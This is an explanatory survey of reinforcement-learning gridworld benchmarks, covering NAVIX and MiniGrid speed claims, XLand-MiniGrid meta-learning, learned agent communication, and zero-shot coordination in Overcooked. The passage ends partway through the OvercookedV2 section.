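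Even with NAVIX's reward, an agent's prospects depend on the time left, because episodes still have a time limit. At step 100, an agent three cells from the goal has a good chance of reaching it, but on the last step it has none, even though the board looks the same. According to *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), to an agent that can't observe the time, the limit looks like a random chance that the episode will end in any state. The paper proposes adding the remaining time to the agent's observations, which would also fix MiniGrid's reward.

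The difference in rewards probably has little effect on past results. Both rewards favour reaching the goal quickly, NAVIX's through the discount factor. MiniGrid's reward also varies less as the agent improves. An agent that finishes DoorKey in 9 to 15 steps earns between 0.946 and 0.968. Pignatelli and colleagues measured speed and published baseline scores, but they did not train agents under both rewards to compare the results.

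A step penalty can also keep MiniGrid's time pressure without the clock. *A Reward-Petri-Net Interpretation of Temporal Behavior Trees* (2026) subtracts 0.9 / (step limit) on every step and gives a reward of 1 at the goal, so a successful agent gets the same undiscounted total as in MiniGrid. An agent that runs out of time gets −0.9 instead of 0. In a world where lava gives 0, this penalty would make an early death better than a long, failed search. Some NAVIX users also add penalties. In *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026), the PPO baseline loses 0.01 for each step and another 0.01 for each collision with a wall.

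### How much faster NAVIX is

Pignatelli and colleagues ran their tests on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. They first timed the simulation alone, with 1,000 steps in 8 parallel worlds, and found NAVIX about 45 times faster than MiniGrid on average. Most of the speedup came from batching. In their conference slides, they reported a speedup of about 7 times on an Nvidia A4000, a cheaper GPU. NAVIX was also faster than MiniGrid when both ran on a CPU, so the GPU accounts for only part of the difference.

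The gap widens as the number of worlds grows. In an empty 8×8 room, MiniGrid could not run more than 16 worlds at once on a machine with 128 GB of memory and needed about a second to advance them 1,000 steps. NAVIX ran about 2.1 million worlds, usually in under a second.

The last test included learning. In 49 seconds, the team trained 2,048 PPO agents at the same time, each with 16 worlds of its own, for 1 million steps in an empty room. Each agent learned alone in its worlds, so the result does not apply to teams of 2,048.

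### Checking the headline figure

The 2024 preprint sums up the last test as a speed-up of over 200,000 times. It calculates NAVIX's speed as

2048 × 1M / 49 s = 668,734,693.88 steps per second

but the expression on the left comes to about 41.8 million. The printed answer is what one gets from 32,768 × 1M / 49 s, and 32,768 is the number of worlds (2,048 agents with 16 worlds each). The figure therefore credits every NAVIX world with a million steps. For MiniGrid, the preprint credits the agent with a million steps in total, 1M / 318 s, or about 3,145 a second.

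Comparing the time per trained agent avoids the problem. NAVIX trained 2,048 agents in 49 seconds and MiniGrid trained one in 318 seconds, so NAVIX was about 13,300 times faster (2,048 × 318 / 49). The figure of 200,000 would be right only if each NAVIX agent had trained for 16 times as many steps as the MiniGrid agent, but the preprint describes the NAVIX runs as 1 million steps.

The NeurIPS version (Pignatelli, Liesen and colleagues, 2025) gives a speedup of 160,000 times instead. This is probably the same error with a different time for MiniGrid. The preprint also gives MiniGrid's time as around 240 seconds, and dividing 668.7 million steps per second by 1 million steps in 240 seconds gives about 160,000. With 240 seconds, the like-for-like speedup is about 10,000 times. The NAVIX package page still advertises 670 million steps per second and a speedup of 200,000 times.

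| What the comparison measures | NAVIX's advantage over MiniGrid |
|---|---|
| simulation alone, 8 worlds, A100 | about 45 times |
| the same on an A4000 | about 7 times |
| simulation alone, as many worlds as each can run | about 130,000 times |
| PPO agents trained per second | about 10,000 to 13,000 times |
| the claim that a week's experiment takes 15 minutes | 672 times |

All of these comparisons use the original Python version of MiniGrid. A fast CPU version such as EnvPool's would probably narrow the gap considerably, but the Pong results suggest that training in JAX would still be much faster.

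### XLand-MiniGrid: learning to learn

XLand-MiniGrid uses its speed for a different purpose, as a test bed for meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on thousands of tasks so that it can work out a new one quickly. DeepMind had done this with XLand, a large 3D world that it never released, and one training run of its agent, Ada, took five weeks. Nikulin and colleagues built a grid version that anyone can use.

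A task in XLand-MiniGrid consists of a goal and a set of rules that turn objects into other objects. In one example, the goal is to have a red circle next to a green circle, but the grid starts without a red circle. One rule says that a blue pyramid next to a purple square becomes a red circle, so the agent has to carry the pyramid to the square, then carry the new circle to the green one. Another rule is a trap that makes the purple square disappear if it ends up next to a yellow circle, after which the task can't be solved.

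The agent normally sees neither the goal nor the rules, so it has to experiment. It gets repeated trials at the same task. After each trial, the objects return in new random positions, but the rules stay the same and the agent keeps its memory. A good agent uses its early trials to discover the rules and its later ones to exploit them. Its network's weights don't change during these trials, so it has to store everything it learns about the task in memory. The training method, RL², is PPO with a recurrent policy whose memory lasts across trials.

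A program generates each task backwards from its goal. It picks the goal, then rules that produce the objects the goal needs, then rules that produce the objects those rules need, and so on. Of these objects, only the ones at the start of the chain appear on the grid. The program also adds useless objects and trap rules, so that trying everything is a bad strategy.

| Benchmark | Levels of rules behind the goal | Trap rules | Most rules in one task | Tasks available |
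|---|---|---|---|---|
| trivial | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 million |
| small | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 million |
| medium | 2 | 3 | 9 | 1 million or 3 million |
| high | 3 | 4 | 18 | 1 million or 3 million |

The last row has 18 rules because making the two objects in a goal may take 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 rules, and the four traps add four more.

XLand-MiniGrid stores each task as a list of numbers, where the first number of each rule identifies its type and the others identify the objects. One compiled program can therefore run a million tasks, whereas JAX would have to recompile the program if each task were a separate piece of code. However, users who want a new type of rule have to edit the library's source code.

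### What the agents learned

Nikulin and colleagues trained agents on a 13×13 grid with four rooms and tested them on 4,096 tasks, with 25 trials each. They recommend judging agents by the 20th percentile, the score an agent matches or beats on 80% of tasks, because easy tasks dominate the average. Training for ten billion steps took three to five hours on one A100. The agents were far from optimal, especially at the 20th percentile.

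Agents trained on the high benchmark for one trillion steps still performed well short of the best possible. The training took 72 hours on eight A100s. Ada had needed more than a week on 64 of Google's own AI chips for 25 billion steps, a fortieth as many.

Agents were also tested on types of goal they had not met in training. The training tasks had only three types: holding an object, standing next to one, and putting two objects next to each other. The test tasks had others, such as placing one object directly above another. Scores fell sharply, even on the trivial benchmark. Its tasks have no rules to discover, so part of the difficulty must lie in recognising a new kind of goal.

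Hidden information doesn't fully explain the low scores either. In another experiment, the agent received the goal and the rules in advance. After training on 65,536 tasks from the medium benchmark, it solved simple new tasks, though not optimally, and its 20th percentile score was still close to zero.

Later work on a larger scale had the same problem. *XLand-100b* (Nikulin and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of 100 billion steps recorded while agents learned nearly 30,000 of these tasks. Collecting it took 50,000 GPU hours, or more than five years on one GPU. Agents trained on such records to pick up new tasks from experience still struggled with unfamiliar ones.

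### What speed can and cannot buy

The clearest benefit is that researchers can repeat experiments many more times. For each algorithm and task, Pignatelli and colleagues tuned their baselines by trying 32 random settings with 16 random seeds each, a total of 512 training runs. They then ran the best setting 32 more times, for 10 million steps each. At the MiniGrid speed they measured, those last 32 runs alone would take 28 hours if done one after another. Few researchers would do that for every task, and many would settle for a handful of seeds. Meta-learning benefits even more, because it needs far more training than learning one task.

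Speed helps much less with tasks that are hard to explore. With seven actions, each extra step multiplies the number of possible sequences by seven, so a world that runs 10,000 times faster would let an agent acting at random find a particular sequence only four or five steps longer in the same time. Real agents do better, partly because they learn along the way. But when the first reward is dozens of steps away, a better method of exploring helps more than a faster simulator.

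Nikulin and colleagues found that XLand-MiniGrid also slowed down on larger grids and with more rules. Their agents trained at up to a million steps a second on one A100 with a 9×9 grid and the trivial tasks, but at only about 20,000 when they received images instead of codes.

Neither suite can test cooperation, a gap that Nikulin and colleagues list among XLand-MiniGrid's limitations. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) points to JaxMARL, a separate library that applies the same techniques to worlds with several agents, including a kitchen game based on Overcooked. Speed is especially useful for studying cooperation because cross-play needs many independent training runs, and a GPU can test all the pairings in batches.

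## Predator-prey, traffic junction and foraging: agents that learn to send messages

Researchers mostly study learned communication in three gridworlds. In predator-prey, agents search for a target. In traffic junction, cars cross an intersection without seeing each other. In level-based foraging, agents have to combine their strength to lift food. The agents can send each other numbers or symbols with no preset meaning, and they have to learn what to send and how to respond.

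### The rules of the three grids

Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026) use predator-prey and traffic junction as tests in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*. In their predator-prey game, predators search a board for one prey that doesn't move. Each predator sees a small window of cells around itself, and can move in four directions or stay put. It loses reward on every step until it reaches the prey, so a good team needs few steps. A predator that has found the prey can tell the others where it is, and one that hasn't can tell them which cells it has searched. Because the prey doesn't move, the team can still rule out cells searched ten steps ago that no predator currently sees, so it helps to remember old messages.

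In traffic junction, cars enter the board at random times and follow routes fixed in advance. A car can only go forward or wait. It loses a little more reward for each step it spends on the board, and a lot for a collision. Each car knows its own position, which the other cars need to know to avoid hitting it.

Level-based foraging gives every agent and every food item a level. Agents next to an item can load it if their levels add up to at least the item's level. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict version, in which an item's level is the sum of the three lowest agent levels. If six agents have levels 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2, each item has level 4 and takes at least two agents to load. If there are only two agents, every item takes both. The rule prevents solo foraging only if no agent's level reaches the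 item level. With levels 1, 1, 1 and 3, the strongest agent could load everything alone. Each agent sees the 3×3 cells around it, which is about 7% of an 11×11 board.

| Grid | What an agent sees | What it knows that others need | Do all current views together give the full state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey | the cells near it | where the prey is, or isn't | not always |
| Traffic junction | its own position and route | where it is | yes |
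| Level-based foraging | 3×3 cells | where an item is and how many agents it takes | not always |

### How agents learn to use a channel

CommNet, from 2016, is one of the earliest designs that trains agents to communicate with neural networks. It works roughly as follows.

1. Each agent's network turns its observation into a list of numbers, called the hidden state.
2. The agent sends this list to the others as its message.
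3. Each agent averages the messages it receives.
4. Its network combines the average with its own hidden state and produces a probability for each move.

Training adjusts the networks' weights using gradients, which measure how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the expected return. The message consists of ordinary numbers, and every calculation between the sender's observation and the receiver's move is smooth, so the gradient calculation can run backwards from the receiver's move, through the message and into the sender's network. Suppose predator B went left after a message from A, and this worked out better than expected. If a larger first number in the message would have made B more likely to go left, training nudges A's weights towards sending a larger number in similar situations and B's weights towards responding more strongly.

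Gradients can't pass this way through a channel that carries symbols, because there are no small changes between one symbol and another to measure. A common remedy is to treat sending a symbol as one more action, and to make symbols more likely if good results followed them. This gives the sender much less to learn from, because it learns whether the episode went well but not whether its message contributed.

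CommNet's averaging dilutes useful messages. If one of five predators has found the prey, its message makes up only a quarter of the average that each of the others receives. TarMAC (2019) lets each receiver give more weight to the messages that seem relevant to it.

IC3Net, also from 2019, added a gate that decides at each step whether an agent sends a message, and gave each agent its own reward. An agent with rivals may gain by staying silent, but one in a fully cooperative game has no such incentive. Canesse and colleagues found that IC3Net's gate stayed open in their tests. *MUTE* (2026) starts with a team that has already learned to communicate. It estimates how much each message contributes, given all the others, and trains the agents to stop sending those that add little.

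### Small messages without small networks

Drones and underwater robots may only be able to send a little data, so researchers want messages to be short. In CommNet, an agent's message and hidden state are the same list of numbers, so an agent that can send only two numbers also has to choose its moves using two numbers.

In SLIM, a design by Canesse and colleagues, one part of the network keeps a 128-number hidden state for choosing moves, and a separate part compresses the observation into a message as short as the channel requires. Messages arrive within the same step. In TarMAC they arrive one step late, so a car in traffic junction learns where the others were one step earlier. SLIM's agents can also store all past messages, and a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) picks out the relevant ones.

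The table shows the average results and standard deviations over four training runs, with 64 numbers per message. CommFormer, from 2024, learns which agents should be connected.

| Task | CommNet | IC3Net | TarMAC | CommFormer | SLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, easy (steps) | 5.68 ± 0.48 | 6.10 ± 0.46 | 6.18 ± 0.50 | 5.00 ± 0.20 | 4.97 ± 0.04 |
| Predator-prey, medium (steps) | 24.78 ± 0.99 | 20.14 ± 2.52 | 17.86 ± 3.46 | 14.06 ± 1.54 | 12.57 ± 0.15 |
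| Traffic junction, easy (% success) | 31.2 ± 19.2 | 85.8 ± 10.0 | 65.5 ± 29.6 | 84.5 ± 13.2 | 99.3 ± 0.3 |
| Traffic junction, medium (% success) | 77.0 ± 5.3 | 80.6 ± 7.4 | 71.0 ± 2.9 | 96.0 ± 4.3 | 97.2 ± 0.8 |

SLIM's teams needed about half as many steps as CommNet's on the medium predator-prey task. The older methods' scores on the easy traffic junction are too erratic to rank, because CommNet did far worse there than on the medium version and TarMAC's runs varied by about 30 points. Canesse and colleagues mostly kept the older methods' published settings but tuned one setting for SLIM, which favours SLIM a little. They also didn't train a team without a channel, so the table ranks the channels but doesn't show how much any of them helps.

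To compare channels fairly, the SLIM paper defines a communication budget as the share of the team that each agent sends to, times the rounds of messages per step, times how many numbers each message contains. An agent that sends one number to half the team in two rounds uses a budget of 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1. The paper trains each method at seven budgets from 64 down to 1. SLIM kept most of its performance on both grids, with a small drop in traffic junction at the tightest budgets, while the other methods got much worse.

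A message limited to one standard 32-bit number can take over four billion values, enough to identify any cell on any of these boards. The older methods probably failed because their networks had shrunk, not because the message was too small.

Storing messages helped in the settings where the theory predicts it should. In predator-prey with eight numbers per message, SLIM's teams took 5.01 steps with stored messages and 5.22 without them on the easy task, and 13.1 and 14.3 steps respectively on the medium task. At the very lowest message budgets on the easy task, storing messages no longer helped.

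The budget doesn't account for delays and lost messages, which occur in real networks. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates a wireless channel in predator-prey with four agents on a 10×10 board. During training, a shared evaluator divides credit for the team's score among the agents. When the evaluator had information on which messages got through, the team settled at 19.7 steps, better than with a standard evaluator that lacked it.

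### Testing whether a message matters

The fairest way to test a communication channel is to train a second team without one and compare the scores. Cutting a trained team's channel avoids the second training run but can exaggerate the channel's value, because the agents never learned to manage without messages. In the corridor example, the partner's bit is worth 0.17, but a mover that learned to rely on it and gets stuck without it loses more than twice that.

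Another option is to shuffle messages between episodes, so that receivers still get normal-looking messages but these no longer describe the current world. Training a team that sees the whole board also helps, because its score is a rough estimate of how much a perfect channel could add. The estimate is rough because more input can make learning harder. In a football simulator, Bae and colleagues' agents did better with designed messages than agents that received the full state.

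But scores don't show how the agents use the messages. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages are related to what it observes or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. Communication requires both, but most measures that Lowe and colleagues found in earlier work tested only signalling.

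One such measure, speaker consistency, is the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

The sum runs over all actions and messages, and it is zero if the message reveals nothing about the action. To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues apply the same formula to the receiver's action. They hold the situation fixed, give the receiver each possible message in turn, and record how its action probabilities change. They call the result the causal influence of communication. In the middle cell of the corridor, a mover that goes left on 0 and right on 1 scores one bit (using logarithms to base 2). In the other cells it scores zero, because its position already tells it which way to go.

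A measure of how messages affect actions should hold the situation fixed. For example, in a game with random payoffs, agent 1 might always truthfully announce its move and agent 2 might always pick the best reply. The best reply depends on the payoffs, so over many games agent 2 chooses each action equally often after each announcement. A measure that only counts which actions follow which messages gives zero, even though agent 2 uses every message.

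Lowe and colleagues trained agents on simple payoff games with a communication channel and found a case of signalling without listening. The messages gave information about the sender's next action but had no effect on the other agent. The signalling was a by-product of the task and the network's design, which can easily happen when one network computes both the message and the action from the same internal features. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) also notes that informative signals do not guarantee communication, since the receiver may be ignoring them.

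In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025), two agents on a grid have to stand on two different goals, and each sends the other one bit per step. On a 6×6 board that both agents could see in full, agent 1 moved up 13.5% of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.5% after a 1. This difference doesn't show that the bit influenced the move, because both agents saw the same board and the bit and the move could each have depended on it. When Hill and colleagues replaced every message with 0, the success rate fell only from 89.4% to 88.6%. When the agents could see only three cells away, the same change lowered it from 31.9% to 30.3%. They conclude that the agents were using the messages. If so, the messages helped very little, and distinguishing a gap of 0.8 points from chance would take roughly 12,000 test episodes with the real messages and another 12,000 with the zeros.

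*Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures listening in four-agent predator-prey by training a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it received. Messages made of continuous numbers gave the best predictions, closely followed by strings of bits. But two predators near the same prey will tend to move towards it whether or not they listen to each other, so here too, accurate predictions don't prove that the messages had an effect.

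### Sending plans

Hill and colleagues' main experiment compares the one-bit channel with one that carries plans. An agent using the plan channel predicts its next three steps from its own policy and a learned model of how the world changes. A second network compresses the predicted steps into a message of eight symbols, each with eight possible values. Agents in both designs learn from a shared reward of 1 for success, with penalties of 0.01 per step and 0.1 whenever both agents stand on the same goal. The agents see objects up to two cells away, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps.

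| Channel | Success on 10×10 | Success on 15×15 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| one learned bit | 30.8% | 12.2% |
| plan in eight symbols | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The plan channel is clearly much better, but it is less clear why. Its messages hold 24 bits per step, compared with one, but a larger channel didn't help on its own, because agents learning a code from scratch failed almost completely once a message had more than three possible values. The planning network could still be the reason, since it might help an agent even if it sent no messages. Despite the paper's title, none of the teams sends percepts (descriptions of what an agent sees), so the experiment can't show that plans are better to send than percepts.

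Two silent agents can always succeed on the 10×10 board, although Hill and colleagues take the silent team's 0.0% as a sign that the task requires communication. The agents can both walk the same closed loop through all 100 cells. Agent B stops for good at the first goal it reaches. Agent A stops at a goal only while B isn't on it, and otherwise walks on to the next one. B stops within 99 steps and A needs at most 99 more, so the pair finishes within the limit. Neither agent needs memory, only its coordinates and a view of its own cell. The silent team's score therefore shows that its training failed. The messages may have made the task easier to learn and quicker to finish.

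Agents can also fail to learn a code from scratch when the task requires messages. In another test, each agent could see only its partner's goal, and the one-bit team didn't learn to succeed.

### Protocols that a language model writes

Bae and colleagues have a language model (GPT-4.1 in most tests) write the agents' communication protocol, so the agents don't have to learn one from scratch. The model reads a description of the task and of what each number in the state and the observations means, then writes a short program that computes the agents' messages from their observations.

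The language model revises the program twice. For each version, Bae and colleagues train a separate network on 5,000 recorded episodes to reconstruct the full state from one agent's history and the messages it receives. In the first revision, the language model adds information to the messages about the parts of the state that each agent fails to recover. In the second, it looks for parts that some agents recover and others don't. The agents then learn to play using the finished program, without the language model.

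They tested this on level-based foraging with two agents and two food items on an 8×8 board, and with six agents and four items on an 11×11 board. Over five training runs in each setting, the agents learned faster and reached higher success rates than agents using any of the earlier communication methods, and they performed nearly as well as agents that received the full state. The revisions seem to matter, since in a set of StarCraft battles the first draft of the program won 68.5% of games, the second 77.8% and the third 82.9%.

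Agents that send everything they observe can do worse than agents that send nothing, which is one reason to design messages carefully. In a StarCraft task with randomised units, agents that broadcast their full observations won 18.4% of games, against 61.7% for the same learning method without messages. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly reports that agents that sent raw observations did worse than all those that communicated in a simple language, even though raw observations contain the most information. The paper attributes this to uncompressed messages being harder to learn from.

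The comparison with earlier methods isn't quite even, because Bae and colleagues' language model is told what the numbers mean, while the other methods have to learn it. Shorter descriptions did almost as well in two StarCraft tests, which suggests that the model doesn't need much detail. People can also read the program, so they don't have to work out afterwards what the messages mean.

### How symbols acquire meaning

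Some researchers study learned codes as a model of how language might begin. *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler game than level-based foraging, with two agents on a 5×5 board who each see 3×3 cells. The board has two items with random scores. Each agent can see the score of only one item, and both agents have to pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment within ten steps. At each step an agent sends one of four symbols. The agents can't see each other, so neither can signal by where it stands.

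The pairs succeeded in more than 95% of episodes, including on scores that they hadn't met in training. A silent pair with one attempt could expect to succeed in at most 50% of episodes. Its best strategy is for each agent to go to the item whose score it knows if that score is in the upper half of the range, and to the other item if not. The agents then choose the same item only half the time. The symbols must therefore have carried information. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues also recovered facts such as the items' positions from the messages with a simple statistical model.

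In a second game, items appear at different times while the two agents are frozen, and the agents must then collect them in order of appearance. They can send messages only from neighbouring cells, so by the time they communicate, the items have already appeared and may be out of sight. The agents developed messages about when and where something had happened.

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues found that an agent that did well with its partner failed when paired with a copy of itself. They had trained the agents separately, each with its own table of what the symbols meant, so the code an agent sent did not have to match the code it understood. Training in larger groups, and sometimes pairing an agent with itself, led to codes that agents could both send and understand. In groups arranged in a ring, where each agent met only its neighbours, agents closer together developed more similar codes.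 Like the conventions in the lever game, these codes can fail with unfamiliar partners.

*Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020) decodes the listener's internal model of the world after each symbol to show what the symbol has come to mean, such as the end of the left corridor or the top of the right one. The listener also passes the test for listening, because its network became more sensitive to the channel as its success rate rose above the 50% possible without messages.

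### Language-model agents on a shared grid

Language models already have a language, so they don't need to invent a code, but they still have to decide what to send and to whom. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a grid game in which four to eight agents collect wood, sand and stone and take them to warehouses. There are 50 maps of 15×15 cells and 50 of 18×18. An agent sees a small window, for example 5×5 cells, and can carry only one type of resource at a time. Each warehouse can hold only a limited amount of each type. An agent can send one message per round to one teammate, who receives it in the next round.

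The score is the number of resources delivered after 50 rounds, as a percentage of the number a planning program with a complete map delivers. The table shows average scores over five runs per map.

| What the agents have | GPT-5-nano | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | DeepSeek-v3.2 | Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the current view | 42.6 | 23.9 | 18.6 | 38.7 |
| A memory of what they have seen | 50.7 | 25.8 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
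| Memory, and messages to random teammates | 53.9 | 26.3 | 54.2 | 53.2 |
| Memory, and a choice of whether and whom to message | 59.0 | 28.6 | 59.0 | 59.8 |
| The same, with a fixed message format | 60.7 | 30.4 | 60.1 | 62.1 |

Good messages added between 5 and 10 points to what memory alone achieved. For DeepSeek and Qwen, memory helped more than messages did. Messages to random teammates made no difference for Qwen. These comparisons are cleaner than removing the message channel from a trained team, because the models weren't trained on the game and hadn't learned to depend on messages. All four models are cheap or older, though, and stronger ones might do much better with or without a channel.

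The fixed format requires an agent to report its state, what it has seen and its plan. It also made messages shorter. Qwen's agents generated an average of 2,167 tokens (word fragments) of messages with the format and 3,548 without it. Choosing a recipient reduces the number of messages but takes some reasoning. With that reasoning included, GPT-5-nano used 10,016 tokens when it chose its recipients and 8,674 when the program picked them at random.

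Chu and colleagues also examined 40 poor runs by hand. Wasted actions were the main problem in 19, too little exploration in 11 and navigation errors in 8. They describe two messages in detail. In one run, an agent was carrying four units of sand, but the only warehouse it could see had no room for sand. A teammate on the other side of the map reported a warehouse with space. The agent walked there and delivered the sand in round 19, raising the team's score from 8 to 12.

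In the other run, an agent carrying four units of sand was standing on a warehouse, and its own display showed no room for sand. A teammate had told it earlier that there was room, so the agent decided the display was out of date and tried to unload, but failed. Because the message changed what the agent did, this would count as successful communication under a test for listening.

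## Overcooked and OvercookedV2: coordinating with an unfamiliar partner

Agents that work out a code together often can't use it with anyone else. Researchers often study this problem in a gridworld kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, where two cooks make soup and share the reward. The cooks have no message channel, but they get used to each other's habits, and agents that cook very well with their training partners often cook badly with others.

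### The kitchen and its five layouts

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built the Overcooked kitchen in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* to test the concern that self-play trains agents to expect a perfect partner. Self-play had produced agents that beat experts at competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake can only help the agent. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts both players. For example, an agent that expects a perfect partner may choose a plan that earns 8 points if the partner does its part but only 1 point, the worst outcome in the game, if the partner doesn't.

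To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps while the soup cooks, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup earns both cooks 20 points. A cook can move up, down, left or right, stay put, or interact with the cell in front. Depending on that cell, interacting takes an onion or a dish from a dispenser that never runs out, puts an item on a counter or picks one up, fills a pot, or serves a soup. An episode lasts 400 steps, so a score of 260 means 13 soups.

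Both cooks see the whole kitchen at all times. They can't enter the same cell or swap places, so they can block each other. Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts, which later studies have continued to use.

| Layout | The kitchen | What the cooks have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | one small shared room | how to avoid collisions |
| Asymmetric Advantages | one cook is better placed to fill pots, the other to deliver soup | who should do which job |
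| Coordination Ring | a loop, with work in opposite corners | how to get round without blocking each other |
| Forced Coordination | neither cook can serve a soup alone | how to share the work |
| Counter Circuit | a larger loop round a counter | that passing onions over the counter beats carrying them round |

### Two ways to fail with a stranger

Hu and colleagues define zero-shot coordination as the problem of choosing a training method that several designers, building agents separately, should agree on. The designers don't know in advance which cooperative games their agents will play, and they can't agree beforehand on how to play. The agents must cooperate when they first meet, with no practice games and no record of each other's behavior.

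The usual test is cross-play, which is easy to run, but passing it is only a minimum requirement. If a method's separately trained agents can't cooperate with each other, they are unlikely to cooperate with anyone else. Agents that can may still fail with a person or an agent from a different method. Researchers call the difference between self-play and cross-play scores the gap.

Two small guessing games show that a gap can have different causes. The first is the cat-dog game, described here as it appears in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026). Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, and Bob sees only the light. She can instead give up 5 points to remove the wall between them, so that Bob sees the animal. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one.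 Either player can also quit, for 1 point if Alice does so and 0.5 if Bob does.

The codes "on means cat" and "on means dog" both earn 10 points in self-play. If strangers use the light, their codes match half the time, and they average 0 points. Removing the wall earns 10 − 5 = 5 points with any sensible partner, but a pair that trains together has no reason to do it, because using the light earns twice as much. The pair does badly with strangers because its code is an arbitrary convention, and more practice together only makes the two surer of it.

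*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) changes the game so that the players need no prearranged code. Alice presses one of several buttons, each with its own two light bulbs. Button *a* lights bulb 2*a* for a cat and bulb 2*a* + 1 for a dog. Even-numbered bulbs therefore always mean cat and odd-numbered bulbs always mean dog, so Bob can guess correctly whichever button Alice presses.

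Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs on this game, and they still failed in cross-play. They failed because each Alice had come to favour particular buttons, so each Bob had learned about only a few of the bulbs and had not learned how to respond when a new Alice lit a different one. A Bob that trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random saw every bulb and then scored perfectly with every partner.

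When Gessler and colleagues left plates on several counters in Carroll's online Overcooked demonstration, some agents stood still in a corner and others kept picking up the same onion and putting it down again, even in Cramped Room, the simplest layout. The agents still had everything they needed to make soup, so they probably got stuck because no training partner had ever left the kitchen in that state.

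### How much of the gap comes from unfamiliar states?

To measure this, Gessler and colleagues trained ten PPO agents in self-play on each of the five layouts, then paired every agent with every other for 500 episodes. They also trained a second group of ten, exposing them to more situations. Before training and at intervals during it, they had all the agents in this group play with each other and saved every tenth state from those games in a shared pool. Each agent still trained only with itself, but started every episode from a state drawn at random from the pool. Both groups had the same total amount of training.

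| Layout | Standard: self-play | Standard: cross-play | Gap | More starting states: self-play | More starting states: cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

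Two of the five layouts show almost no gap even after ordinary self-play, so they can't distinguish good zero-shot coordination methods from bad ones. In the other three, the new starting states raised cross-play scores a lot, and no pairing failed completely any more. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap comes largely from poor state coverage, and that Overcooked is therefore unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

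Their results support a weaker version of this claim. The gap shrank by 87% in Forced Coordination and 58% in Counter Circuit, but only 40% in Coordination Ring. Across the three layouts combined, it fell from 283 points to 123.

Part of the remaining gap between self-play and cross-play may come from differences in skill. In Coordination Ring, half the agents in the second group scored about the same in self-play as the standard agents, while others found a faster strategy that scored about 300. If a mixed pair works at the pace of its slower member, cross-play scores will fall below the self-play average even if the agents' habits don't clash. Conventions may also contribute, since cooks in a ring have to go round it either clockwise or anticlockwise. Gessler and colleagues suspect that the gap in this layout comes from two equally good strategies.

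Another problem with the experiment is that the pool of starting states came from games between the same ten agents that Gessler and colleagues later tested together. The agents never practised with one another, but each practised in kitchens that its future partners had left behind, with onions and plates where those partners tend to put them. This gave it information about those partners that a stranger would lack. The shared pool could also have nudged all ten agents towards the same habits, which would shrink the gap by helping them agree on a convention and not only by making them more adaptable. Testing them with ten new agents that had contributed nothing to the pool would help separate the two effects.

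I would still expect most of the original gap to be about unfamiliar states, given that cross-play scores roughly doubled in two layouts.

 

### OvercookedV2: a hidden recipe

Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 so that cooks would need information from each other. Each cook sees only nearby cells, up to two cells away in the main experiments. A recipe consists of three ingredients chosen from several types, and a block called the recipe indicator shows the current recipe to any cook close enough to see it. The game picks a random recipe at the start and after each delivery, and it also randomises where the cooks begin. Without this randomness, agents could learn the recipe in training, like the mover in the corridor whose goal was always on the left.

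The right dish earns 20 points, and the wrong one loses 20. The main layouts have only two possible recipes, so a cook with access to everything could ignore its partner, alternate between the two dishes and get about half of them right. The penalty brings that strategy's average score down to zero.

Gessler and colleagues designed three kinds of layout, each in a simple and a more complex version. In all of them, only one of the two cooks can see the recipe.

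In the Grounded Coordination layouts, the cook who knows the recipe can press a button that shows it to the other cook for a few steps, but this deducts 5 points. The informed cook could avoid the deduction by leaving an ingredient on a counter as a signal, but a stranger may misread it. The cat-dog game poses the same choice. A correct dish earns 20 points, so pressing the button first leaves 15. If a stranger reads the signal correctly half the time, the average is 0, because a wrong dish loses 20 points.

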